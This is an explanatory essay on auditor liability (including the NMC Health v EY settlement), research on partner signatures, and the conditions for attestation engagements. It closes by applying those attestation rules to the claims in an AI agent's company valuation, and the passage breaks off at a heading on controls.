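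Because of Caparo, NMC's shareholders could not expect to recover their own losses from its auditor. But the company itself could sue for negligence, and its administrators did so in 2022 over EY's audits for 2012 to 2018. They claimed more than £2.4 billion including interest, according to ION Analytics' *NMC drops GBP 2.4bn English negligence claim against EY*. English law has no equivalent of section 323's cap, which would have limited damages for seven negligent audits to €28 million.

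The trial ran from May to October 2025. The administrators argued that EY had kept auditing NMC despite suspecting that managers were lying about documents it needed (Bloomberg Law covered the opening in *EY Accused of Negligence at £2 Billion Trial Over NMC Health*, 2025). EY replied that it had been "duped by an army of fraudsters" who controlled the company from top to bottom (Faulkner, *EY Blames 'Army Of Fraudsters' For NMC Health Collapse*, 2025). It also said that the administrators had pursued EY instead of others who might have covered the losses.

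The administrators dropped the claim on 29 January 2026, while the judge was preparing her judgment, so she never ruled on it. Their next progress report showed that they had received £105.5 million to resolve the claim, and a spokesperson said EY had not admitted liability (City AM's *EY coughs up over £100m to settle NMC Health court conflict*). The payment was about 4% of the amount claimed.

Much of the money went on the litigation. *NMC Health v EY* (Bubb Humfryes, 2026) reports that the administrators repaid about £48 million to the investors who had financed the case, plus a return of about £22 million. The administrators also received about £6.45 million in fees under an arrangement that paid them more if they recovered more. That leaves roughly £29 million, before deducting legal costs that the outside funding did not cover.

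Bubb Humfryes, whose commentary is sympathetic to auditors, calls this a solid result for EY and infers that EY's arguments had serious merit. The low figure does suggest the administrators saw a real risk of losing, or of winning much less than they claimed. But they could have feared losing on causation rather than on the quality of the audits. EY could argue that if the people running NMC were part of the fraud, those people would have ignored or hidden any warning. The settlement left open how sophisticated a fraud must be to excuse an auditor, and how far EY could rely on the local firms in its network that did much of the work.

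Auditors have lost such cases in England. In *AssetCo v Grant Thornton* (2019), the firm admitted negligence in auditing a company whose senior managers were dishonest, and the High Court awarded about £22 million after a 25% reduction for the company's own fault. A judgment in the NMC case would have shown whether the same approach works for a loss a hundred times larger.

Any money left for NMC's creditors goes largely to banks. Bubb Humfryes objects that these banks were better placed than EY to investigate NMC before lending, and may have been more to blame for their losses. That may be true of some of them, but an auditor can demand a company's records and question its staff every year, while a bank deciding on a loan relies largely on what the borrower gives it, including the audited accounts.

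## Do liability and a named signature make audits better?

Damages usually arrive years after investors lose their money, and often cover little of the loss. The stronger argument for making auditors liable is that the threat of a lawsuit should make them more careful. Some regulators also hope that the partner in charge will take more care if the public knows who she is. Researchers can test both ideas because countries and states have changed their rules at different times.

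### How much care does a lawsuit buy?

Economists treat the auditor as someone choosing how much to spend on extra work. If she spends *x*, she has a chance *p(x)* of missing a material misstatement, and this chance falls as *x* rises. If a miss costs her *D* in damages, her total expected cost is

*x* + *p(x)* × *D*

An auditor's combined cost of audit work and expected damages is lowest when the last euro of work reduces expected damages by exactly one euro. Up to that point, an extra euro of work saves her more than a euro in expected damages, and beyond it, less.

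Suppose a basic audit leaves a 4% chance of a miss, each further €100,000 of work halves that chance, and a miss causes €50 million of damage. The table shows the auditor's expected damages with no liability cap and with Germany's current and former caps for negligence in audits of listed companies.

| Extra work | Chance of a miss | No cap | €16 million cap | €4 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
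| None | 4% | €2,000,000 | €640,000 | €160,000 |
| €100,000 | 2% | €1,000,000 | €320,000 | €80,000 |
| €200,000 | 1% | €500,000 | €160,000 | €40,000 |
| €300,000 | 0.5% | €250,000 | €80,000 | €20,000 |
| €400,000 | 0.25% | €125,000 | €40,000 | €10,000 |
| €500,000 | 0.125% | €62,500 | €20,000 | €5,000 |

Without a cap, the auditor spends €400,000. The fourth €100,000 saves her €125,000, but a fifth would save only €62,500. With the €16 million cap, she stops at €200,000, and her chance of a miss is four times as high. With the €4 million cap, even the first €100,000 would save her only €80,000, so she does only the basic audit.

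An audit firm's own wealth limits its liability in the same way, since a firm worth €16 million can't pay €50 million. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) models the audit fee as reflecting both the information the audit provides and the value of users' claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit proves substandard. Clients of a rich firm are therefore paying partly for a kind of insurance, although the profession says auditors are not insurers.

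The example also assumes that every miss comes to light and that the auditor always pays. If only a third of misses came to light, roughly the share of frauds that Dyck and colleagues estimate is detected, the uncapped auditor would spend €200,000, the same as under the €16 million cap.

More care is not always worth the money, and spending the fifth €100,000 in the table would prevent less than €100,000 of harm. Damages can also exceed the harm to investors as a group, because when one investor pays too much for shares, another has usually sold them at the inflated price.

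### Why the threat may weaken or misfire

*Insurance* can remove much of the incentive. If the auditor pays only the first €2 million of any award and her premium doesn't depend on how carefully she works, the first €100,000 of extra work saves her just €40,000. An insurer that could observe her work and set her premium accordingly would restore the incentive, but insurers have struggled even to estimate the risk. Lennox and Li report in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (2012) that open claims against Britain's six largest firms rose from three in 1983 to 627 in 1993, and that insurers became unwilling to cover them. ICAEW, the English accountancy institute, says that the largest firms can't buy enough cover and that everyone pays for claims through premiums and audit fees. Insurance therefore probably reduces the threat of liability more for small firms than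 for large ones.

*Vague standards* make it hard to know how much work is enough. In most negligence cases, an auditor who did what the standards required owes nothing, even if she missed something. If courts clearly demanded €300,000 of extra work in the example, she would do exactly that much. If she can't tell what a court will demand, she may do far more to be safe. But if she expects a judge who knows the company collapsed to find fault with any audit, meeting the standard no longer protects her, and she again weighs each euro of work against expected damages.

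*Auditor Reputation Concerns, Legal Liability, and Standards* (2020) presents a model in which liability under a lax standard can weaken an auditor's concern for her reputation, so that she works less than she would with no liability. In the same model, liability under a strict standard strengthens that concern.

*Defensive work* protects the auditor without necessarily helping users. She may fill the file with routine checks that look good in court, or issue a going-concern warning, which says that a company might fail, when she doesn't expect it to. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business (2013), research covering 24 years found that going-concern warnings reduced the overall amount of auditors' settlements. More warnings can therefore be a sign of better auditing or of more self-protection.

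Auditors can also avoid lawsuits by refusing risky clients. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, cite Shu's finding that auditors' resignations partly reflect a rising risk that the client will be sued. After a large firm resigned, the client tended to move to a smaller one. Stricter liability could therefore leave the riskiest companies with auditors who have less wealth at stake.

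*The small number of large firms* makes the heaviest penalties less credible. Lennox and Li cite a 2006 estimate that an award of €200–400 million could bring down one of the Big Four in Britain. The figure is presumably higher now, but NMC's administrators claimed £2.4 billion. After Andersen's collapse, governments have good reason to avoid losing another large firm, since many companies would have few auditors left to choose from. Ruinous claims will deter the firms less if they expect to be rescued.

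### What happened when liability changed

Auditors face stricter liability for the accounts a company uses in a share offering than for its later accounts, so researchers can compare the same company under both levels of liability. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008), in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees*, compared accruals, the gap between profit and cash flow, in the two sets of accounts. Accruals were negative before the offering and lower than afterwards, which means that companies reported profits more cautiously when their auditors faced stricter liability.

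That fits the model, but other things change along with the auditor's liability. Bankers and lawyers also examine the accounts before an offering, managers face stricter liability too, and the company then has new money to spend, which can itself affect accruals.

The 1995 US reform reduced auditors' liability, which made it possible to test the effect of lower liability on audits. *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) examined the last audit reports of 383 listed companies before they filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. After adjusting for each company's size, financial stress and defaults, it found that auditors gave fewer going-concern warnings after the reform. All of these companies went bankrupt, so the missing warnings were real misses, but the sample can't show whether auditors also gave fewer false warnings about companies that survived.

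The study has no comparison group either, because the reform covered the whole country. Lennox and Li point out that all the major US firms also gave their partners limited liability at about the same time, so the effects of the two changes are almost impossible to separate.

Differences between US states solve part of this problem. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013), found that auditors were more likely to warn about financially distressed companies from states with strict auditor liability rules. They also found that after California in 1992 and New Jersey in 1995 sharply restricted outsiders' right to sue auditors for negligence, warnings about distressed companies in both states fell relative to those elsewhere. A national recession or a new auditing standard would have affected the other states too, so this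 comparison is the strongest evidence in this section that liability changes auditors' behaviour.

In *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, Gaver, Paterson and Pacini studied a different outcome, the reserves that private insurers set aside for future claims. They analysed 3,107 reserve figures from 1993 to 2004 and also concluded that state liability rules affect auditors. An insurer's reserve is a large estimate that the auditor has to challenge, so it may be better evidence about the audit than a warning is.

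Neither result proves that liability made auditors better at their work. An auditor who simply becomes more cautious will warn more companies, which catches more of those about to fail but also raises more false alarms. An auditor who learns more about her clients can both miss fewer failures and raise fewer false alarms. A fall in warnings could mean that auditors in California and New Jersey had become careless, or that they had stopped protecting themselves with warnings they didn't believe in.

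The effect may also be smaller today. Most of these data come from before or soon after 2003, when the PCAOB began to take over supervising US auditors. *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?* reports that the risk of lawsuits motivates auditors less when they face a greater risk from regulators. If auditors already work more carefully because they expect an inspection, the threat of a lawsuit leads to less further improvement.

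### Protecting partners' houses

In a traditional partnership, every partner's personal property is at risk if one of them botches an audit. Lennox and Li give the example of a firm with $50 million of its own that loses a $150 million lawsuit. The partners lose the $50 million, and creditors can pursue their houses and savings for the other $100 million. In a limited liability partnership (LLP), the firm still loses its $50 million, but only the negligent partner's personal property is at risk.

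Limited liability could make audits better or worse. Partners in an LLP have less reason to check one another's work or pay for training. But each has more reason to do her own audits well, because being careful protects her house, whereas in a traditional partnership she could still lose it through a colleague's mistake.

Britain has allowed audit firms to become limited liability partnerships (LLPs) since 2001. Lennox and Li followed 95 firms, 38 of which switched, through almost 393,000 audits from 1999 to 2008. They compared how audits changed at firms that switched and firms that didn't, which controls for lasting differences between firms and trends that affected all of them. They found no significant change in how often auditors gave reservations or warnings, in unusual accruals, or in how well accruals matched cash flows. The firms that switched didn't lose market share or have to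 cut their fees, so clients apparently saw no decline in quality either. These firms also took on relatively more listed companies, which are riskier to audit than private ones.

The firms chose whether to switch, and larger firms with riskier clients were more likely to do so. However, eight of the 11 firms that explained why they had kept unlimited liability said they didn't want to publish their own accounts, as LLPs must. That reason has little to do with how carefully a firm audits, which makes the comparison more convincing.

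The result is only weak evidence that liability doesn't matter, because an LLP's own money and the negligent partner's property remain at risk. Fewer than 3% of the audits were of listed companies, so the averages mostly describe audits that were unlikely to lead to a large lawsuit. Lennox and Li cite a Chinese study by Firth and colleagues that instead found a difference: firms organised as companies, which protect even negligent partners, gave fewer reservations and warnings than unlimited partnerships. Protecting the negligent partner may be what weakens audits, though Lennox and Li also note that China had weaker institutions to keep auditors honest.

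### Does reputation work without lawsuits?

In the United States, the audit firms with the most to lose in court also have the most valuable reputations, which makes the effects of liability and reputation hard to separate. Researchers have therefore looked for scandals in countries where investors could hardly sue. One was at ComROAD, a German technology company audited by KPMG. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that the shares of KPMG's other German clients fell by 3% around the events of the scandal, after adjusting for market movements. The fall was larger at companies that probably most needed a trustworthy audit. More clients than usual also left KPMG that year.

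Skinner and Srinivasan see two weaknesses in this case. German investors could sue auditors, although the law capped damages. Also, most of the clients that left were small and recently listed, like ComROAD, so KPMG may have dropped them to reduce its risk.

They studied ChuoAoyama, PwC's affiliate in Japan, where investors almost never sued auditors successfully. ChuoAoyama audited Kanebo, a cosmetics company that had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Three of the firm's auditors were charged and admitted taking part. In May 2006 Japan's financial regulator announced that it would suspend most of the firm's audit work for two months, a far harsher penalty than people had expected. PwC moved some clients, including Sony and Toyota, to a new, smaller firm.

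ChuoAoyama had 469 listed clients in the year before the suspension. A year later, 107 fewer companies used it or either of its PwC successors. About 24% of its clients changed auditor that year, while other large Japanese firms lost no more than 2.5% in any year the study covered. Larger companies and those with more room to grow were the most likely to leave.

Japanese partners sign audit reports in their own names, so Skinner and Srinivasan could check whether clients that changed firms were following their old auditors. None of the clients that left after the suspension were. Many clients did follow their auditors in 2007, when another accounting scandal had led ChuoAoyama's main successor to close and all its clients had to move. The clients that left after the suspension therefore seem to have been looking for different auditors.

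The suspension also made it easier to leave ChuoAoyama. Japanese law requires companies to have an auditor at all times, so many clients had to find a temporary one anyway, and some may have left because it was convenient. The evidence from share prices is less clear. Skinner and Srinivasan found only a small fall among ChuoAoyama's clients, while Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, found a significant one.

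Clients and investors can punish an audit firm for losing its reputation, but it is less clear that fear of this punishment prevents bad audits. ChuoAoyama or its predecessor had been implicated in frauds at three other companies before Kanebo, yet only the regulator's action prompted clients to leave. Skinner and Srinivasan also cite a British study by Lennox, covering 1987 to 1994, in which clients generally stayed with their auditors after an audit failure. Clients may leave only when a regulator or newspaper publicizes the failure.

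### Signing and naming

A partner who signs an audit opinion in her own name is publicly accountable for it. Britain has required such signatures for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that in the first year unusual accruals fell, companies became less likely to hit earnings targets (hitting them can be a sign of manipulation), and auditors gave more qualified opinions. Audit fees also rose, as one would expect if partners did more work or charged for the extra risk.

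The British signature rule took effect during a financial crisis, which could have caused some of the same changes. Carcello and Li therefore compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, and the results still generally indicated better audits. But Blay and colleagues studied the Dutch signature rule and found no substantial change in audit quality.

In 2009, American regulators considered requiring partners to sign audit reports, arguing that the act of signing would itself affect partners psychologically. Audit firms objected that partners were already accountable and that signing would expose them to more lawsuits. The compromise, in force since 31 January 2017, is the separate filing that names the partner on the PCAOB's website up to 35 days after the company files the report.

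Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees both rose significantly in the first year of the new rule. But comparing one year with the next can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of anything else that changed. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found similar improvements and then checked them against two groups that the rule should not have affected. The first group was companies that had already named the partner at shareholder meetings and posted a record of it online. The second was companies whose auditor had signed the report just before the rule began.

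Most of the improvement disappeared. On eight of nine measures of quality, companies newly covered by the rule did not change detectably more than the comparison groups. On the ninth, they recognised bad news in their profits somewhat faster. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the first comparison group but not the second. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that any effect on the other eight measures was probably smaller than a third of a standard deviation, so a modest improvement remains possible.

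Naming partners may also have made some auditors defensive. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that going-concern warnings became more common under the rule, and so did false alarms. We would expect this if partners became more cautious without learning more about their clients.

The names have proved more useful to investors as partners build up a record. Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson (*Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) found that when a company corrected its published accounts, shares in the same partner's other clients did 0.86 percentage points worse than those of other companies affected by the news, or $8.6 million for a client worth $1 billion. A first-year study could not have found this effect, because investors had no track records to use yet. Aobdia advises the PCAOB, which wrote the rule.

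If a partner's mistakes can hurt her other clients' share prices, she has a new reason to be careful, and audit committees have a reason to ask for a different partner. *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, models a possible drawback of naming partners, which is that firms deliberately assign them to less suitable clients so that rival employers can't easily spot the best partners.

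The British and American results may differ because signing a report feels more personal than appearing in a database. American partners may also have had less room to improve, because they already faced PCAOB inspections and class actions, which British law doesn't allow. The Dutch result doesn't fit the first explanation, since partners there sign too. With so few countries to compare, the crisis in Britain or differences in method could explain the gap just as well.

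### What the studies support together

There is fairly good evidence that auditors become more cautious when they have more to lose in court. The evidence that they find more misstatements is much weaker, because the studies measured accruals and going-concern warnings, which are only indirect signs of detection. None of the studies tested whether liability makes auditors more likely to confirm cash balances directly with the bank, a step Wirecard's auditor did not take with OCBC.

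The size of the threat matters less when other pressures are already strong, which may be why audits changed so little when British firms became LLPs and American partners were named. This doesn't show that a country could safely remove liability, inspections and reputation together. The most worrying case in the model is a very low liability cap, which the British LLP study doesn't test because those firms could still lose everything they owned. A personal signature is easy to add and may help by giving the signer a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give her better evidence.

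## What must a subject be like before anyone may attest to it?

An audit is the best-known kind of attestation engagement, in which an independent practitioner reports on a statement that someone else has measured against stated criteria. In a financial audit, the criteria are the accounting rules. Practitioners also report on carbon emissions, data security and compliance with contracts, and could in principle report on AI-produced analyses. But they must refuse the work if the subject doesn't meet certain conditions.

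### Conditions for accepting the work

The general international rules are in the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), usually called ISAE 3000 (Revised). Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner must establish that:

- the parties have suitable roles, including a preparer with its own reasonable basis for the statement
- people can identify the subject and measure it consistently
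- the criteria are suitable, and the intended users will be able to see them
- the practitioner can expect to get enough evidence
- the conclusion will appear in a written report
- the engagement has a rational purpose.

If a condition is missing and the client can't fix the problem, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires it. If the law does require it, the report may not claim to follow the standard. A practitioner who discovers after accepting the engagement that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing and may not give a clean conclusion.

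The IAASB states that a subject unfit for reasonable assurance is also unfit for limited assurance. If competent people measuring the same thing would get very different answers, doing a less thorough check doesn't make the benchmark any more reliable.

Evidence can be missing even when the criteria are excellent. A company may want to show that its emissions have fallen since 2010, but if it has thrown away its fuel bills from that year, nobody can check the starting figure.

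The condition about purpose is meant to stop engagements that would leave users with a false impression. Guidance from XRB, New Zealand's standard setter, on the international standard describes a drinks company that uses a lot of water in a dry region. If the company had only some of its sites checked each year, the engagement would probably lack a rational purpose, because users have an ongoing interest in its water use.

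The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has similar rules for work that PCAOB standards don't cover. Its section AT-C 105 applies to every attestation engagement, and AT-C 205 adds rules for examinations, which give reasonable assurance. Both sections are based on ISAE 3000 (Revised), according to the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy.

### What makes criteria suitable

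ISAE 3000 (Revised) lists five attributes of suitable criteria, while AT-C 105 lists four, which the AICPA's *Introduction to Sustainability Examination and Review Engagements* sets out. The last column of the table shows how a courier company's criteria for judging its own service could lack each attribute.

| International attribute | US attribute | What it means | How the courier could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
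| Relevance | Relevance | The information helps users decide (international), or the criteria are relevant to the subject (US) | It judges its service by how often it washes its vans |
| Completeness | Completeness | Nothing is missing that could reasonably affect users' decisions | Its on-time rate ignores lost parcels |
| Reliability | Measurability | Measurements are reasonably consistent | It promises "prompt" delivery without a time limit |
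| Neutrality | Objectivity | The criteria are free from bias | It says "our service is excellent", and its managers decide what counts as excellent |
| Understandability | None | Users can understand the information | It publishes a "service index" of 7.3, from a formula few customers can follow |

Suppose the courier collects 1,000 parcels, delivers 900 on time and 50 late, and loses 50. Its on-time rate is about 95% if it counts only delivered parcels and 90% if it counts every parcel it collected. A practitioner could confirm the arithmetic either way, but a customer choosing a courier needs the 90% figure.

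The US list does not include understandability as a separate attribute, so the service index could pass if the formula were unbiased, complete and consistent. But the AICPA notes that users may need extra disclosures to understand the information, so the difference is smaller in practice. The lists also differ on relevance, but this matters little because both definitions of completeness refer to users' decisions.

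"Our service is excellent" also fails on measurability, because "excellent" has no fixed meaning. The AICPA gives a similar example, "we are an ethical company", which a practitioner can't examine unless the company states criteria that allow consistent evaluation. Often the best solution is a narrower claim, such as "we delivered 90% of parcels within 48 hours of collection".

The PCAOB's *AT Section 101* treats a subject as measurable if competent people using the same criterion would ordinarily get materially similar results. ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different presentations of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under a rule. If so, the rule is probably too vague to use by itself, and management has to write down how it applied the rule.

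Competent people may still choose different criteria. In the PCAOB's example, one company measures customer satisfaction by whether it resolves every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. A local monopoly might do well on the second measure and badly on the first, so users need to know which one the company chose. The company can publish its criteria or include them with the statement, or the practitioner can put them in the report. Some criteria, such as distance measured in feet, need no explanation.

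### Established criteria and home-made ones

Established criteria come from the law, or from recognised expert bodies that follow an open process, such as publishing drafts for comment. Practitioners may presume that these criteria are suitable if they are relevant to users and nothing suggests otherwise. Criteria from bodies that the AICPA's Council has designated are suitable "by definition", according to the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). This avoids arguments about suitability in every engagement, but it also lets the profession approve its own criteria.

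A company may write its own criteria, which the practitioner must then test against the attributes. This adds the risk that the company will choose criteria that make it look good, perhaps after seeing its results. It can also choose which measures to submit. Suppose a company tracks 20 sustainability measures, of which 12 improved this year and eight got worse, and it asks for assurance on five that improved. All five figures may be correct, but together they give a false picture of the company. The AICPA tells practitioners to consider whether a company has selected measures in this way.

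Under the international standard, criteria designed for one engagement are unsuitable if they produce misleading information or a misleading report. The IAASB considers it desirable for the intended users or the client to acknowledge that such criteria suit the users' purposes. The users' agreement is better evidence of this, since a client that wrote the criteria will naturally approve of them.

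Practitioners can also compromise their independence by helping to prepare the information, because they may end up checking their own work. According to XRB, a practitioner may help a company document criteria it has already developed, but may not take over management's responsibility for choosing them.

### Greenhouse gas emissions

Companies calculate most of their emissions instead of measuring them. For example, a company that burns a million litres of diesel multiplies that volume by about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre to get 2,700 tonnes. A practitioner can compare the litres with suppliers' invoices and check that the conversion factor suits the fuel.

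Deciding which emissions belong to the company is harder. The AICPA lists three common approaches, based on the company's share of ownership, its financial control and its operational control. Suppose a company operates and owns 40% of a plant that emits 100,000 tonnes a year. It reports 40,000 tonnes based on ownership and 100,000 based on operational control. If another owner operated the plant, the company would report zero based on operational control.

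These are materially different answers from the same facts, so "we followed accepted practice" would fail ICAEW's test. The company has to choose an approach, disclose it and apply it consistently so that the practitioner can check the figure against it.

Even with good criteria, the figure may be imprecise, and more checking generally can't change that, as with a bank's loan losses. According to the AICPA, high uncertainty doesn't necessarily make a subject unsuitable, but users may need a range. If the diesel factor could be 10% too high or too low, the 2,700 tonnes could be anywhere from about 2,430 to 2,970. Leaving out one depot's fuel would be an error, which the company must correct rather than include in the range.

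According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), 73% of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023 had a third party check at least part of it. Internationally, a new standard on sustainability assurance, ISSA 5000, will replace the separate standard on greenhouse gas statements for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *Sustainability Assurance*, 2025). The AICPA has proposed its own sustainability sections, which would take effect in June 2029.

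### Controls at a service company

A hospital that stores patient records with a cloud company can't easily inspect that company's systems, and the company can't let thousands of customers inspect them. In a SOC 2 examination, one practitioner examines the company's controls and writes a report for its customers to read.

The practitioner uses the AICPA's trust services criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. CertPro, which sells these examinations, explains in *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that every engagement covers security, and that whether it covers the other four depends on what the company promises its customers and what data it handles. A hospital therefore has to check that the report covers privacy.

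The criteria state what controls must achieve, and the company designs controls to achieve it. For example, to keep unauthorised people out, it may decide to cancel employees' access within 24 hours of their departure. The practitioner first considers whether this control would work if everyone followed it. She then checks whether they followed it by selecting 40 former employees from the payroll records and comparing their leaving dates with the access logs. If three could still log in a week after leaving, she has to decide whether other controls made up for the failure.

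A type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, while a type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period. Customers usually learn more from type 2, because a well-designed control is useless if nobody follows it. Neither type rules out a future break-in by hackers.

### Financial forecasts

As with a pending lawsuit, a practitioner can't check how a forecast will turn out, but can examine its assumptions and calculations. In the United States, the practitioner gives an opinion on whether management has presented the forecast according to professional guidelines and whether the assumptions provide a reasonable basis for it. The practitioner also warns in the report that actual results will usually differ from the forecast, perhaps materially. Under the international standard on forecasts, ISAE 3400, practitioners ordinarily give a more cautious conclusion about the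 assumptions, worded negatively as in a review.

Suppose a 200-room hotel forecasts that it will fill 70% of its rooms next year at €120 a night, for revenue of about €6.1 million. The practitioner can check the multiplication, compare the occupancy rate with past years and similar hotels, and look for evidence for the price. If a recession then cuts occupancy to 50%, revenue falls to about €4.4 million. The forecast was badly wrong, but the opinion may still have been sound. The opinion would have been unsound if the practitioner had ignored a letter in the hotel's files from its largest tour operator, cancelling next year's bookings.

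Assumptions that look reasonable separately can be too optimistic together. If the hotel's costs are fixed at €5.5 million, its forecast profit is about €630,000. If the occupancy and price assumptions are both 5% too high, which might be within the reasonable range for each, the actual profit is only about €60,000. The practitioner should check whether the assumptions all push the forecast in the same direction. The PCAOB expects the range of reasonable estimates to be wider for forecasts than for hard data, which also gives an optimistic manager more room.

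### Findings without a conclusion

If there are no criteria for an overall conclusion, the client can ask for *agreed-upon procedures* instead. The practitioner carries out specific checks and reports the findings without a conclusion. A prospective buyer of the courier company might ask an accountant to compare 50 recorded deliveries with customers' signatures. The accountant reports that 46 had matching signatures and four had none. The buyer has to decide whether the four matter and whether to trust the company's other records.

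The IAASB doesn't count agreed-upon procedures as assurance, although American standards include them under attestation. The procedures still have to be precise. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, the parties must agree on the criteria for the findings, and the procedures must be likely to produce reasonably consistent findings. A practitioner could therefore agree to compare each delivery with a signature, but not to "review the quality of service".

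The main weakness is that whoever chooses the procedures also limits what the practitioner can find. Checking signatures for 50 recorded deliveries can't reveal parcels that the courier never recorded. The PCAOB's standard restricts the report to the parties who agreed to the procedures and presumably understand these limits. The Journal of Accountancy explains that the AICPA's newer rules allow reports for general use, with extra disclosures to reduce misunderstanding. General-use reports are convenient for clients but riskier for outsiders, who may see an accountant's name and assume the overall result was good.

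### Can good criteria still mislead?

A statement can comply with precise, published criteria and still mislead its users, as Enron's use of the 3% rule showed. People can also change their behaviour to suit a criterion. If a courier measures the share of parcels that arrive within 48 hours, a driver has good reason to deliver a parcel that has waited 47 hours before one that has waited 60. The older parcel has already missed the target, so delaying it another week doesn't lower the on-time rate. The rate rises while some customers get worse service, and a practitioner can still correctly report that it is accurate.

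One reply is that such criteria were never suitable, because they left out how late the late parcels were. That reply fits the definition of completeness, but it requires practitioners to foresee how people will exploit the criteria. They have less reason to look for such gaps in established criteria, which they may presume suitable.

A broader rule, such as "deliver with reasonable speed", would cover the late parcels, but two practitioners could disagree about whether the courier had followed it. Making a criterion broader makes it harder to check, though often also harder to exploit. The courier could reduce the problem by also reporting the average delay and the number of lost parcels, which can be measured consistently and would reveal neglected parcels.

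Requiring suitable criteria also leaves important questions unanswered. Investors may care more about whether the courier is well run than about its on-time rate, but only the on-time rate has an obvious measure. Without suitable criteria, a signed opinion that the courier is well run would leave investors relying on the practitioner's personal judgement, which a second practitioner would have no agreed way to check.

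## Which claims about an AI-produced analysis could be attested?

Suppose an investment fund is considering buying a maker of laboratory equipment for €120 million. The fund's adviser assigns the valuation to an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks largely by itself. The agent reads 400 documents about the company and delivers a spreadsheet, 300 cited facts, a forecast and a recommendation to buy.

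The agent expects the company to generate €8 million in cash next year and that amount to grow by 3% a year. The fund wants a return of 9% a year. A common formula divides next year's cash by the difference between the two rates:

value = €8 million ÷ (0.09 − 0.03) = about €133 million

The fund would like an independent practitioner to attest that the valuation is right. She would have to refuse, because competent valuers could reach very different figures from the same documents. But she could attest to some of the narrower claims in the valuation. The adviser would have to act as the preparer, because an AI agent can't take responsibility for its statements as a company's management does.

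### Six claims in one valuation

The table applies the general attestation rules to each claim.

| What the fund wants to know | What a practitioner could check | Assurance it could bear |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic is right | The formulas carry out the stated method and give the stated result | Reasonable |
| Each cited fact is in its source | Each figure appears in the cited document, for the same period and part of the business | Reasonable |
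| No relevant document was left out | The agent opened every file supplied, and the files include every contract on the company's register | Reasonable for this version, none for the broad claim |
| The method is accepted | The valuation follows a named standard and discloses the choices the standard leaves open | Reasonable |
| The forecast is reasonable | Evidence supports the assumptions, and they fit together | Usually limited under international rules, reasonable under American ones |
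| The recommendation is sound | It follows from the fund's written rule for buying companies | None, except for this version |

The *arithmetic* meets every attribute of suitable criteria, but the fund hardly needs a signature for it, because anyone with the spreadsheet can recalculate it in seconds. If a claim is precise enough for a program to test, users can ask for the test instead of an opinion. A practitioner is more useful for questions a program can't settle, such as whether the €8 million should include the cost of replacing old machines.

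A program can also check whether a *cited fact* appears in its source, at least if the fact is a number or a quotation. Deciding whether the source supports what the agent wrote takes more judgement. For example, the agent may write only that sales grew by 12% when the annual report attributes most of that growth to an acquisition. Two careful reviewers would usually agree about such cases, so the claim that sources support the cited facts is measurable.

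If the practitioner checks 60 of the 300 facts at random and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are wrong. That still allows for up to 14 wrong facts, and one of them could be the basis for the €8 million. She should check every fact that greatly affects the value and sample the rest. Even then, she would be confirming only that the facts match their sources, and the sources could be false, as the letters that Wirecard's trustee sent to EY were.

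Claims about *missing documents* are harder to attest to because nobody has a list of everything relevant. The agent's logs can show that it opened all 400 files, but not what the company withheld. The practitioner can compare the files with outside lists, such as court records, and attest to that comparison. She couldn't give even limited assurance on the broader claim that nothing relevant is missing, because that claim isn't measurable.

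The agent may also have opened an important document and ignored it. Suppose it cited 60 documents and left 340 uncited, including a letter in which the largest customer cancels its orders. A practitioner who reads 60 of the uncited documents at random has an 82% chance of missing the letter. She could read all 340, but the fund used an agent partly to avoid paying a person to do that.

Dividing future cash by a required return is an *accepted method*, but the result depends on the growth rate and required return chosen. If growth is 2% instead of 3%, the company is worth about €114 million, less than the asking price. If the required return is also 10% instead of 9%, it is worth €100 million. All three valuations use the same method, so an opinion that the method is accepted gives little support to the figure of €133 million. An adviser who wants the deal to go ahead could try several growth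 rates and keep the one that justifies the price.

The practitioner can examine the *forecast* like any other, by looking for evidence that 3% growth is plausible. She doesn't need to know how the agent arrived at 3%, because who proposed the figure doesn't affect whether the evidence supports it.

The *recommendation* depends on what else the fund could buy, how much it has borrowed and how much risk it will accept. Competent advisers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to buy. The fund could write a rule, such as buying when the estimated value exceeds the price by at least 10%. The agent's estimate is 11% above the price, so a program could confirm that the recommendation follows the rule. But the fund would still have to judge whether 10% is enough of a margin and whether to believe the forecast.

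### "Produced under these controls"

The adviser could instead claim to have produced the valuation under stated controls. It might state, for example, that staff used only an approved version of the agent, that nobody could change the agent's instructions without permission, and that a senior analyst reviewed every draft.

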